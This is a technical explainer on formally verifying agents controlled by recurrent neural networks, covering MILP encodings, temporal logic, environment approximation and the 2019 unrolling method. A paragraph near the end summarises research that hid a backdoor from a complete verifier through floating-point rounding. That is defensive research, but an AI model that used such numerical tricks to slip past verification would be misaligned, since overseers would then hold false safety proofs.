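# Formal verification of agents controlled by recurrent neural networks

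## What is a recurrent agent, and what does it mean to verify one?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it for decades to computer chips and handwritten programs. Neural networks, functions whose numerical parameters are learned in training, are harder to verify because nobody wrote down the reasoning that leads from their inputs to their outputs. Verification is harder still when the network controls an agent, a program that repeatedly observes its environment and picks an action that changes it, and even harder when the network is recurrent. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence and passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state serves as the agent's memory, so the next action can depend on everything the agent has observed.

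Verifying such an agent means proving that it meets a requirement in every run from a given set of starting states, or finding a run in which it fails. A typical requirement is that a pendulum never tips past a certain angle. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian et al., 2019) gave the first published method for this problem, which rewrites the recurrent network as a larger network without memory.

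### Why an agent needs memory

A photograph of a swinging pendulum shows its angle but not its direction of travel. The right push depends on both, so an agent that receives one photograph at a time cannot choose well from the latest one alone. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the agent's observation leaves out part of the environment's state. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) explains that the agent must then estimate the state from the history of observations, which requires some compressed record of that history.

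One crude remedy is to give the network several recent observations at once. DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari games, took the last four frames as input, which works as long as those frames contain the missing information. In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone replaced the stack of frames with a recurrent layer that reads one frame at a time. Their agent matched DQN's performance and handled partial observability better.

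It is less clear what the hidden state contains. The standard reading, set out in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), is that it approximates a belief, which is a probability distribution over the environment's possible states given all past observations and actions. The exact belief would give a controller all the information it needs. But the recurrent part of an agent can provide useful memory without being trained. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left that part at its random initial values and trained only the parts around it. In one agent, 787,968 of 1,119,746 parameters stayed random. These agents still recalled inputs over hundreds of steps and did about as well as fully trained ones on most tasks, with modest losses on a few. There is therefore no reason to expect that a person could interpret the numbers in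 the hidden state, so verification has to work from the weights.

How much memory helps also depends on what the agent can observe. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compared dosing agents with and without recurrence. The recurrent agents had a limited advantage when the current observation gave the full state, and a much larger one when observations were noisy and incomplete.

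### Feed-forward and recurrent networks

A feed-forward network has no memory, so the same input always gives the same output. It passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the bias) and applies a simple function to every entry. In most work on verification, that function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

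A recurrent network adds a loop. With o_t for the observation at step t and h_t for the hidden state after the network has read it, the update is

h_t = ReLU(W_h h_(t-1) + W_x o_t + b).

The matrix W_h determines how the old memory affects the new one, W_x determines how the current observation affects it, and b is the bias. A further layer turns h_t into the action a_t. Akintunde and colleagues omit b and start the memory at all zeros, while Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) allow a bias and any fixed starting vector. The difference is small, since an extra input that always equals 1 can replace the bias.

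Bollig also suggests viewing the network as an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as it reads symbols. The hidden vector is the state and the observation is the symbol. Because the states are vectors of real numbers, there are infinitely many of them, and a computer cannot go through them one by one as it can with the finitely many states of an ordinary automaton.

### The closed loop

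The agent and its environment form a closed loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state s_t, and the network updates its memory and outputs an action. The action moves the environment to s_(t+1), from which the next observation comes. The complete state of the system is the pair of s_t and the agent's memory, since two runs can reach the same environment state with different memories and then diverge. In the 2019 model, a state and an action determine the next state. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses non-deterministic environments, which can move to any of several next states, with no probabilities attached.

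A small system shows what memory can do to the loop. The environment is a single number s, which starts somewhere in the interval [1, 2]. The agent's job is to bring s down to zero without going below it. Its memory is also a single number, with h_0 = 0, and the rules are

h_(t+1) = ReLU(0.5 h_t + s_t), a_t = h_(t+1), s_(t+1) = s_t − 0.5 a_t.

The index of h runs one ahead of the general formula, so h_t is the memory with which the agent enters step t. Working forward from an arbitrary s_0 gives the whole run:

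| Step t | State s_t | Memory h_t | Action a_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s_0 | 0 | s_0 |
| 1 | 0.5 s_0 | s_0 | s_0 |
| 2 | 0 | s_0 | 0.5 s_0 |
| 3 | −0.25 s_0 | 0.5 s_0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 s_0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 2 the state is at its target, but the memory still holds s_0, so the network computes ReLU(0.5 s_0 + 0) = 0.5 s_0 and the agent pushes the state down again. The state drops to −0.25 s_0 at step 3 and stays there. The agent can't push it back up because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

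Without memory, a_t = ReLU(s_t) and the agent does not overshoot. Each step halves s, so s approaches zero without crossing it. The agent observes s in full and does not need memory; the example includes memory only to isolate its effect. Checking only one or two steps reveals no problem with either agent.

The example also shows why checking one decision at a time is not enough. With an empty memory, the recurrent agent moves any s ≥ 0 to 0.5 s, which is safe. It makes the unsafe push only after earlier steps have built up its memory. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write more generally in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a trained agent's actions shape the states it meets, and that errors tolerable at each step can compound into a failure many steps later.

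### Testing and verification

Testing means running the system from some chosen starting states and watching what happens. In the example, any three-step test exposes the overshoot, since every starting state leads to it. Failures in trained agents are seldom this easy to find. If the requirement were only that s never falls below −0.45, then only starting states above 1.8 would violate it, because s_3 = −0.25 s_0. Ten starting states drawn uniformly at random from [1, 2] would all miss that region about 11% of the time. With more state variables, the bad region can be a far smaller share of the whole. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) notes that the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite, so no one can try them all.

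Verification treats the starting states as a set. The reachable set at step t contains every state the system can be in after t steps. For the state s in the example, the reachable sets are [1, 2] at the start, [0.5, 1] after one step, the single point 0 after two and [−0.5, −0.25] after three. The requirement s ≥ 0 holds at a step exactly when every state in the reachable set satisfies it, so it fails at step 3.

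Exact reachable sets are often too complicated to compute for a network of useful size, so many methods compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If this larger set is safe, so are all the reachable states. If it is not, the unsafe states in it may be unreachable. For example, one simple method keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number. After one step it records h_1 in [1, 2] and s_1 in [0.5, 1], but not that h_1 is always twice s_1. From those limits it derives h_2 = 0.5 h_1 + s_1 in [1, 2], and then s_2 = s_1 − 0.5 h_2 in [−0.5, 0.5]. The true value of s_2 is always 0, so the method raises a false alarm one step before the real failure.

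A verification method is sound if the requirement holds whenever the method reports that it holds. Liu and colleagues define a method as complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that doesn't exist. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Methods that rely on over-approximation usually give up completeness for speed.

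Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, show the benefit of completeness. They took a feed-forward network that recognises handwritten digits and checked, for each test image, whether changing every pixel by at most 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could alter the network's answer. They found such a change for 4.38% of the images and proved that none exists for the rest. They caution that even a complete method leaves some questions open once the user sets a time limit.

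### Requirements about time

"Never goes below zero" is a statement about a whole run. To write such statements precisely, verifiers use linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced for computer programs in 1977. Its basic statements describe a single moment, and in this field they are linear inequalities about the environment's state, such as s ≥ 0. Temporal operators specify when these statements hold.

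| Operator | Reading | Everyday use | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| next P | P holds one step from now | "The next stop is the station." | next (s ≤ 1): true |
| P until Q | Q holds now or later, and P holds at every step before that | "The doors stay locked until the train has stopped." | (s > 0) until (s = 0): true, with s = 0 at step 2 |
| always P | P holds now and at every later step | "The fire exit is never blocked." | always (s ≥ 0): false, from step 3 |
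| eventually P | P holds now or at some later step | "The bus will come." | eventually (s < 0): true, at step 3 |

"Until" is stricter than in ordinary speech. If the train never stops, the sentence about the doors is false, even if they stay locked for ever.

A system satisfies a formula when every run from every starting state satisfies it, so a system can fail both a formula and its negation. In the example, the system fails "s ≥ −0.45 after three steps" because runs that start above 1.8 violate it, and it fails "s < −0.45 after three steps" because all the other runs violate it.

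A bounded property concerns a fixed number of steps, and an unbounded one concerns all future time. Akintunde and colleagues give a bounded example in which a cart on a track 100 units long must be at most 10 units from the start after five steps. "Until" also has a bounded version, in which Q must hold within k steps. It needs no special treatment because it expands into a finite list of alternatives: Q holds now; or P holds now and Q at the next step; or P holds now and at the next step, and Q at the one after; and so on up to k. (Hosseini and colleagues give the same expansion, but their printed formula swaps P and Q.) "Always" can't be expanded into a finite list because it covers every future step.

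### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

A common way to check a bounded property is to search for a violation. The verifier encodes the starting states, the network, the environment and the negation of the requirement as constraints, then passes them to a solver. Any solution is a concrete run that violates the requirement. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the requirement holds.

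These solvers handle linear constraints. In a linear program, every constraint is a linear equation or inequality over real-valued variables, and fast algorithms exist for solving it. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) also lets some variables be restricted to whole numbers, often just 0 and 1. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) applied MILP to networks without memory two years before the recurrent case. Applying a network's weights and biases is already linear, and so is the environment in the example. Only the ReLU is nonlinear, because its graph has a kink at zero.

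Let x be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose that x lies between known limits l < 0 and u > 0. One binary variable d, equal to 0 or 1, is enough:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u d, y ≤ x − l (1 − d).

Suppose l = −1 and u = 2. If d = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x, this forces y = x, and y ≥ 0 then means x cannot be negative. If d = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x means x cannot be positive. The last constraint becomes y ≤ x + 1, which already holds because x is never below −1. The binary variable therefore selects one side of the kink, where the constraints allow only the correct value of y. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves the equivalence in both directions for any valid limits.

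Practitioners call this the big-M encoding, after a version that uses a single large constant M in place of both −l and u. *SART* (2026), an attempt to reduce the number of binary variables, still starts from that version.

Many ReLUs need no binary variable. If the limits show that x is never negative, then y = x; if x is never positive, then y = 0. Only an unstable ReLU, whose input may fall on either side of zero within the computed limits, needs a binary variable, d. Fixing every d leaves a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time, as *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) notes. But n unstable ReLUs allow 2^n combinations of these values, and because the problem is NP-complete, no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

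Good solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, and tight limits make them much faster. When Tjeng and colleagues used looser limits, computed for all possible images rather than only those near the image being checked, the average time to solve one problem rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

A verifier can also drop the whole-number condition and let d take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program but introduces an over-approximation. For example, with l = −1 and u = 2, an input of x = 0 now permits any output from 0 to 2/3.

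In the running example, the inputs to the ReLU during the first three actions lie in [1, 2], [1, 2] and [0.5, 1]. All are positive, so with these exact limits the three-step check needs no binary variables. The solver looks for an s_0 in [1, 2] with −0.25 s_0 < 0, which every starting state satisfies. At the fourth action, the ReLU input is exactly 0 in every run, but the method that keeps only separate limits for s and h places it in [−1.25, 1.25]. That method therefore needs a binary variable to choose between the two ReLU cases, even though both give the same output here.

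## Which systems and properties do the methods cover?

A solver can check a closed loop exactly only if the environment, the observations and the starting states can be written as linear constraints, as the network can. In 2019, Akintunde and colleagues defined a class of systems that meets this condition, along with a small language for stating requirements. Later papers extended both the class and the language.

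### The 2019 system, part by part

The table lists the parts of the definition and fills them in for the small agent above that pushes s past zero.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States S | Everything the environment can be, as vectors of real numbers | All real numbers s |
| Observations O | Everything the agent can receive | All real numbers |
| Observation function o: S → O | What the agent observes in each state | o(s) = s |
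| Transition function t_E: S × Act → S | The next state, given a state and an action | t_E(s, a) = s − 0.5a |
| Agent act: O* → Act | The action, given all observations so far | The network with weights 0.5, 1 and 1 |
| Initial states I, a subset of S | Where runs may start | The interval [1, 2] |

Act is the set of actions, and O* is the set of all finite sequences of observations. The agent is defined as a function of its whole history, and the network uses its hidden state to compute that function. Since the memory starts at zero and the transition function returns a single state, each initial state leads to exactly one run.

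The system is partially observable when the function o hides part of the state from the agent. For example, for a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity v, o(θ, v) = θ hides the velocity. If o returns the state unchanged, the agent observes everything, as in the study's pendulum experiment, where the network received both the angle and the velocity. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can handle a network with memory, but on a task that doesn't require memory.

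The network has one recurrent layer and one output layer, both with ReLU, so its outputs are never negative. The pendulum agent needs both negative and positive forces, so it uses two outputs and applies a force of −1 if the first is larger and 1 if the second is larger.

The observation function, the transition function and the set of initial states must all be linearly definable, which means expressible by finitely many linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Piecewise-linear functions meet this requirement. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio et al., 2018), which introduced the model for agents without memory, gives the example of a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track of length 10. The cart has position p and velocity u, and the agent applies a force a between −1 and 1 for one second. The new position is p + u + a/2 and the new velocity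 is u + a, unless the cart would run off the track, in which case it stops at the end. Each case is linear, and so is the condition that selects it. If the cart met air resistance proportional to u², its transition function would no longer be linearly definable.

### What the property language can express

A property in the 2019 language has one of two forms. "C after k steps", written X^k C, means that C holds after exactly k steps. "C1 until C2 within k steps", written C1 U^≤k C2, is the bounded "until" described earlier. A constraint C compares two quantities, each a state variable or a constant, or joins several such comparisons with "or". The language has no sums, so to state a limit on x + y, a user must add a state variable that holds the sum.

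The first form checks a single moment. A pendulum proven to be upright enough after eight steps could still have dipped too far after five and recovered. To cover the whole period, the user has to run a separate check for each step.

C can't contain "and" because the verifier searches for violations by giving the solver the negation of C. Suppose a car must pass a tree on the left or on the right, so that x ≤ 4 or x ≥ 6. A violation needs both x > 4 and x < 6, which a linear solver can take as a list of constraints that must all hold. If the car must instead stay in its lane, with x ≥ 4 and x ≤ 6, a violation is x < 4 or x > 6, which such a list can't express.

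The ban matters little for a statement about one moment, because the user can check x ≥ 4 and x ≤ 6 separately. ("Or" can't be split like this, because some runs may pass the tree on the left and others on the right, so neither half is true of every run.) The ban matters more for "until". Two separate checks can't establish that a train will be at the platform and standing still within ten steps, since the train could pass the platform at speed and stop further on. MILP doesn't require the ban, because one more binary variable would let the solver choose between the two kinds of violation. The 2019 language allows equality, which already needs such a choice because the negation of x = y is x < y or x > y.

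The two forms can't be nested either, which rules out "within ten steps the train stops, and then it stays still for five". Akintunde and colleagues give no separate reason, but their algorithm suggests one. It adds constraints one step at a time and checks for one fixed pattern of failure for each form. A nested property can fail in many patterns. For example, the train may never stop, or it may stop at step 3 and leave at step 6. This too is a limit of the algorithm rather than of the problem, since Hosseini and colleagues showed in 2025 that any bounded formula, nested or not, can be rewritten as a finite combination of statements about single steps.

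A smaller difficulty is that MILP solvers accept ≤ and ≥ but not < and >. The negation of s ≥ −0.5 is s < −0.5, and the nearest constraint that a solver accepts is s ≤ −0.5. In the overshooting example, s_3 = −0.25 s_0, so the solver would return s_0 = 2, where s_3 is exactly −0.5, as a violation of a property that holds. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva et al., 2021) avoids this by allowing only strict inequalities in properties, so that their negations are non-strict. The 2019 pendulum property, θ > −ε for a small positive ε, is also strict, so it avoids the problem too.

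### Wider classes of systems

That 2021 paper is the journal version of a 2020 conference paper by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, which went back to agents without memory but let the environment be non-deterministic. One of the journal version's test cases is a 3 × 3 grid of ice with two holes. Each action has three possible results, because the agent may move in the direction it chooses or slip to either side. The tool proved that the trained agent avoids the holes for up to ten steps however it slips, but found that the agent isn't guaranteed to reach the goal in a given number of steps. The model has no probabilities, so one very unlucky series of slips is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the agent would usually reach the goal in time.

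Because runs now branch, these papers state properties in a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL), which distinguishes "in every run" from "in some run". For example, it can express that wherever the agent is after three steps, it still has some way of reaching the exit in two more. Linear temporal logic can't express this because its formulas describe one run at a time.

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) combines memory with non-determinism. It also allows several recurrent layers, general linear inequalities, and "and" and "not" in constraints, and adds the unbounded property "always C". In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues extended coverage to systems with several agents, each with its own observations and memory, and to all properties expressible in linear temporal logic.

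| Paper | Memory | Agents | Environment | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues, 2018 | None | One | Deterministic | Reaching given states; taking given actions |
| Akintunde and colleagues, 2019 | One recurrent layer | One | Deterministic | "C after k steps"; "C1 until C2 within k steps" |
| Akintunde and colleagues, 2020 (journal version, 2021) | None | One | Non-deterministic, with a limited number of next states | Bounded CTL |
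| Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023 | One or more recurrent layers | One | Non-deterministic | The 2019 forms with "and" and "not"; "always C" |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2025 | One or more recurrent layers per agent | Several | Non-deterministic | Full linear temporal logic |

The environments in the third row allow only a limited number of next states, which can represent slipping in one of three directions but not a gust of wind that may take any strength between two limits. The 2023 and 2025 definitions in the last two rows allow any linearly definable set of next states, including a whole interval. An interval can represent the gust, as well as an error whose exact size is unknown, which matters when the model of the environment is only approximate.

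### LSTM and GRU networks

Many recurrent agents use a long short-term memory network (LSTM) or a gated recurrent unit (GRU) in place of the simple ReLU update. Both have gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step to decide how much of its memory to keep. For a single unit, the GRU update is

h_t = (1 − z) h_(t−1) + z c,

where the gate z comes from the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the proposed new content c comes from the similar curve tanh, which runs from −1 to 1.

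Neither curve consists of straight pieces, so the ReLU encoding does not apply. Replacing the curves with straight pieces would not be enough, because the update also multiplies two varying quantities. If z and c both equal x, their product is x², which no finite number of straight pieces matches exactly. The LSTM also uses curves and products of varying quantities.

Hosseini and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include LSTMs and state-space models such as Mamba. However, their solving methods assume that each part is linearly definable or has been approximated by something that is, and all the agents with memory in their experiments are plain recurrent networks. The exact methods therefore do not cover LSTMs or GRUs. A verifier can still enclose each curved activation function and each product between piecewise linear bounds, but it then loses completeness.

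### Is a linear environment realistic?

Real dynamics are seldom linearly definable. Even the equation for a pendulum includes a sine. Hosseini and colleagues nevertheless call the assumption of linear definability "insignificant", partly because piecewise linear functions can approximate nonlinear systems arbitrarily closely. The 2018 paper by Akintunde and colleagues relies on a similar fact, the universal approximation theorem, by which feed-forward networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as required.

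The theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists, but not that a particular trained network is one. In 2018, the researchers trained small ReLU networks to imitate sin θ and cos θ and used them to build the pendulum's environment. The 2019 study also replaced the pendulum with a trained ReLU network, so its results apply to that network. The 2018 definition allows any measure of error and gives the average difference over a representative sample as an example. This average can be small even when the error at some state is large, which matters because a verifier searches for states where something goes wrong.

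*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec et al., 2025) tests whether the error of a network that predicts the next 50 states of a small nonlinear system ever exceeds 0.1. On held-out data, the network's mean squared error was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. The method certified the 0.1 bound on 99.03% of the input region but still found 29 counterexamples.

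### One pendulum step, worked through

With the constants in the 2018 paper, the pendulum obeys

v' = v + 0.75 sin θ + 0.15a, θ' = θ + 0.05v',

where θ = 0 is upright, v is the angular velocity, and the push a lies between −2 and 2. Suppose the pendulum starts at rest at θ = 0.5 and the agent pushes back as hard as it can, with a = −2. The requirement is that the pendulum starts to swing back, so v' < 0. In fact v' = 0.75 × 0.479 − 0.3 = 0.060, and the pendulum keeps falling.

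A model could approximate the sine between 0 and π/2 by the straight line 0.637θ, which meets it at both ends. At θ = 0.5 the line gives 0.318, so v' = −0.061. A sound and complete verifier would correctly prove v' < 0 for this model, even though the real pendulum falls.

Bounding the error and adding it to the model fixes this. On this range the line is never above the sine and at most 0.211 below it, so the new model lets sin θ take any value from 0.637θ to 0.637θ + 0.211. The environment is now non-deterministic, and v' can take any value from −0.061 to 0.097. This interval contains the true value, so the false proof is no longer possible.

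The error term makes some true properties unprovable. From θ = 0.3, the real pendulum swings back, with v' = −0.078. The model with the error term gives an interval from −0.157 to 0.002, which extends slightly above zero, so the proof fails. Two line segments that meet on the sine curve at π/4 follow the curve more closely. The error on the first segment is at most 0.03, the interval shrinks to between −0.097 and −0.075, and the proof succeeds. The solver then needs an extra binary variable to choose between the two segments.

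The errors accumulate over several steps. If the sine is off by at most 0.03 at every step and the pushes stay the same, the angle after eight steps can be off by about 0.05. The smallest margin in the 2019 pendulum experiments was π/70, or about 0.045. The pushes may also change. The agent in those experiments chooses between −1 and 1, so a tiny error near the point where it switches can reverse a push and change the next velocity by 0.3. Akintunde and colleagues warned in 2018 that longer runs need finer approximations.

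Counterexamples are easier to trust than proofs because anyone can replay them in the original equations, whereas a proof has no single run to replay. For the requirement θ > −π/70, the 2019 tool returned a run in which three pushes of −1 take the pendulum from upright and at rest to an angle of −0.046. The same pushes give −0.0464 in the exact equations, so the failure is real as long as the network still chooses them there.

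The equations also need checking, because a verifier cannot detect that it has been given the wrong model of the pendulum. The rule printed in the 2018 paper uses the new velocity to update the angle, as above, but the numbers in its worked example match an update that uses the old velocity. From the same starting state, the angle after three steps is 0.039 with the new velocity and 0.026 with the old.

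### Methods that bound the error

In *OVERT*, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) object to earlier work, including the 2018 paper, on the grounds that finding no counterexamples in a data-driven model that only approximates the dynamics proves nothing about the original system. Their tool, OVERT, instead computes bounds that enclose the dynamics. It first breaks a formula such as sin(x² + y − log z) into a chain of simple functions and additions, then replaces each curved function with piecewise linear upper and lower bounds.

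OVERT bounds a curve with straight lines. Where the curve bends upwards, as x² does, the line segment between any two of its points lies above it and every tangent lies below it. The reverse holds where the curve bends downwards. OVERT places the breakpoints to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. If the numerical routine places them badly, the bound is looser but still valid. To handle a product, OVERT shifts both factors to make them positive and uses xy = exp(log x + log y), which contains only functions of one variable and a sum.

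One of the paper's examples uses four segments for each bound on tanh, for inputs between −π/2 and π/2. The approximation can then be off by more than 0.1. At x = 0.794, the true value is 0.661, but the bounds allow anything from 0.654 to 0.794. More segments tighten the bounds but add binary variables. An LSTM would need such bounds for every gate at every step.

OVERT's agents have no memory, but its bounds describe the environment, so they would work equally well with a recurrent agent. Because the bounds over-approximate the environment, a proof also holds for the original system, but a violation may be a false alarm, so the user has to replay it there.

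Mathiesen and colleagues keep the trained network but prove a limit on its error. They require that the network N stay within ε of the true dynamics f at every state in a chosen region. Every run of the real system is then also a run of

x_(k+1) = N(x_k) + d,

where each entry of the disturbance d may take any value between −ε and ε. This holds only while the run stays inside the region, so a proof about the agent must also show that it never leaves.

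To establish ε, the method divides the region into boxes. In each box, it replaces f with a linear function plus a proven bound on the error, and a network verifier searches for a point where N could differ from f by more than ε. If N is within ε of the true f at that point, the method splits the box and tries again. It certified each of ten test networks with three layers of 64 units in under 95 seconds. dReal, a solver that works with the nonlinear formulas directly, finished only two within an hour. Large networks take much longer to certify, and checking a network of five layers with 128 units each against a much larger one took more than 89 hours.

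The same technique works when the network replaces the controller. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a controller that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step, which is slow. A network imitates this controller, and the network's error acts as a bounded disturbance on the action. The original controller was designed to tolerate disturbances of that size, so its guarantees carry over to any network that meets the bound.

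The 2019 and 2025 papers on recurrent agents describe no such error term, so the pendulum properties they prove hold for the approximated pendulum. The system classes in the 2023 and 2025 papers could include the term, because their environments may move to any point in an interval.

### Rounding errors and solver tolerances

A proof can also fail to match the running program because the mathematics treats numbers as exact, while the deployed network and the solver both round them. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that rounding inside a MILP solver could in theory produce invalid results, but reported no such problem in their experiments.

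One source of error is that solvers accept nearly whole values for d, the binary variable that selects a side of the ReLU. Gurobi, which the 2018, 2019 and 2025 tools use, by default treats any value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. For example, under the constraint y ≤ u d, a neuron that is off should have d = 0 and y = 0. If the solver returns d = 0.00001 and the upper limit u is 2, y can reach 0.00002, which hardly matters. But if the user sets u to a million to be safe, y can reach 10. The 2018 encoding used a single constant, chosen to be large enough for every neuron. In their 2021 paper, Akintunde and colleagues compute separate limits for each neuron, which keeps this error small.

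Slack of this kind lets the model behave in ways the network does not, so it tends to cause false alarms, and replaying the run exposes them. False proofs are more dangerous, and they can arise when rounding makes the real network behave in ways the exact model does not. For example, in the single-precision arithmetic that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216. A network that adds 16,777,216 to an input of 1 and then subtracts it therefore returns 0, while exact arithmetic gives 1.

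In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues exploited this effect to hide a backdoor from a complete verifier. Very small random changes to the weights disabled that backdoor, but the researchers expected other numerical attacks to be possible. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that tampering is unnecessary, by finding inputs that a complete verifier had wrongly declared safe for ordinary trained networks. Both studies used feed-forward image classifiers. A recurrent agent feeds its rounded memory into the next step, so rounding errors can also build up over a run.

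The simplest remedy for rounding error is to add a margin. Sidrane and colleagues raise each upper bound and lower each lower bound by a small amount, so that rounding can't push the curve outside them. A user can also add a margin to the requirement, for instance by proving θ > −0.044 when θ > −0.045 would be enough. A more thorough remedy is to bound the network's rounding error and add it to the model as another disturbance. If the agent picks the push with the larger output, the model must then allow either push whenever rounding could change which output is larger.

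## How did the 2019 study reduce a recurrent agent to a feed-forward network?

Akintunde and colleagues rewrite the recurrent network as a feed-forward one, a method they call unrolling. This works because a bounded property covers a fixed number of steps, so the agent repeats its loop a fixed number of times. Existing methods for feed-forward ReLU networks can then check the unrolled network.

Take three observations and a memory that starts at zero. Substituting the update rule into itself, without a bias, gives

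h_3 = ReLU(W_h ReLU(W_h ReLU(W_x o_1) + W_x o_2) + W_x o_3).

The network now has no loop, only three nested layers that share the same weights. It is almost a feed-forward network, except that o_2 and o_3 enter partway through. In a standard feed-forward network, each layer takes input only from the layer before it, so the early layers have to pass o_2 and o_3 forward to the layers that use them.

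### Two ways to carry the observations

The study gives two constructions. Input on Start multiplies every observation by W_x in the first layer and passes the products to later layers. Input on Demand passes the observations forward unchanged and multiplies each one by W_x in the layer that uses it. The tables show both constructions for three observations, where W_o is the weights of the output layer. In the matrices, a semicolon starts a new row of blocks, I copies a vector and 0 drops it.

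| Layer | Reads | Matrix, Input on Start | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o_1, o_2, o_3 | [W_x 0 0; 0 W_x 0; 0 0 W_x] | h_1, W_x o_2, W_x o_3 |
| 2 | h_1, W_x o_2, W_x o_3 | [W_h I 0; 0 0 I] | h_2, W_x o_3 |
| 3 | h_2, W_x o_3 | [W_h I] | h_3 |
| 4 | h_3 | [W_o] | The action |

| Layer | Reads | Matrix, Input on Demand | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o_1, o_2, o_3 | [W_x 0 0; 0 I 0; 0 0 I] | h_1, o_2, o_3 |
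| 2 | h_1, o_2, o_3 | [W_h W_x 0; 0 0 I] | h_2, o_3 |
| 3 | h_2, o_3 | [W_h W_x] | h_3 |
| 4 | h_3 | [W_o] | The action |

For n observations, every layer l from 2 to n has the same form as layer 2 here. Its lower row copies the n − l vectors that later layers still need, and disappears when l = n. (The study prints the transposes of these matrices, with one carried vector too few from layer 2 onwards. This must be a misprint, since layers of the printed sizes don't fit together.)

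The study illustrates both constructions with four observations of two numbers each and three hidden units. Input on Start has layers of 12, 9, 6 and 3 nodes before the output, 30 in all. Input on Demand has layers of 9, 7, 5 and 3 nodes, 24 in all. Input on Demand is smaller whenever an observation has fewer numbers than the hidden state. Input on Start would be smaller for an agent that reads 100 pixels into 20 hidden units, because each observation has more numbers than the hidden state.

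The carrying nodes are needed only because each layer can read only the previous layer. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) describe unrolling without this restriction in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. They make one copy of the network per time step and feed each observation directly into its own copy, so five steps need exactly five times as many neurons as the original network.

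### The running example, unrolled

The agent that pushes s past zero has recurrent weight 0.5, input weight 1 and output weight 1. Since multiplying by 1 changes nothing, the two constructions coincide, with the matrices

[1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1], [0.5 1 0; 0 0 1], [0.5 1] and [1].

In the run from s_0 = 2, the agent observes 2, then 1, then 0. The first layer passes on (2, 1, 0). The second layer computes ReLU(0.5 × 2 + 1) = 2 and passes on the last observation, giving (2, 0). The third layer computes ReLU(0.5 × 2 + 0) = 1. The network then outputs 1, which is the unsafe third push, a_2 = 0.5 s_0.

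Akintunde and colleagues prove that the unrolled network and the recurrent one give the same output on every sequence of n observations, for each construction. The proof goes layer by layer. After layer 1, the first block is ReLU(W_x o_1), which is h_1 because the memory starts at zero. If the first block after layer l − 1 is h_(l−1), then layer l adds W_h h_(l−1) to W_x o_l and applies the ReLU, which gives h_l. After n layers the first block is h_n, and both networks apply the same output layer to it.

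### Why carried values must keep their sign

That argument assumes that each observation reaches the layer that uses it unchanged. But the study's definitions give every hidden layer a ReLU, which would clip negative observations to zero. Suppose the observations are 1 and −1, with the weights of the running example. The true memory is ReLU(0.5 × 1 − 1) = 0. If the first layer clips the carried −1 to 0, the second layer computes ReLU(0.5 × 1 + 0) = 0.5 instead.

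The theorems therefore hold only if the carrying nodes have no ReLU. The researchers evidently intend this, since they describe each value in Input on Start as "passed unchanged" to the unit that needs it. In MILP, a node without a ReLU is a single equation and needs no binary variable. A network restricted to ReLUs could carry ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) separately and subtract the second from the first later, but it would need twice as many carrying nodes.

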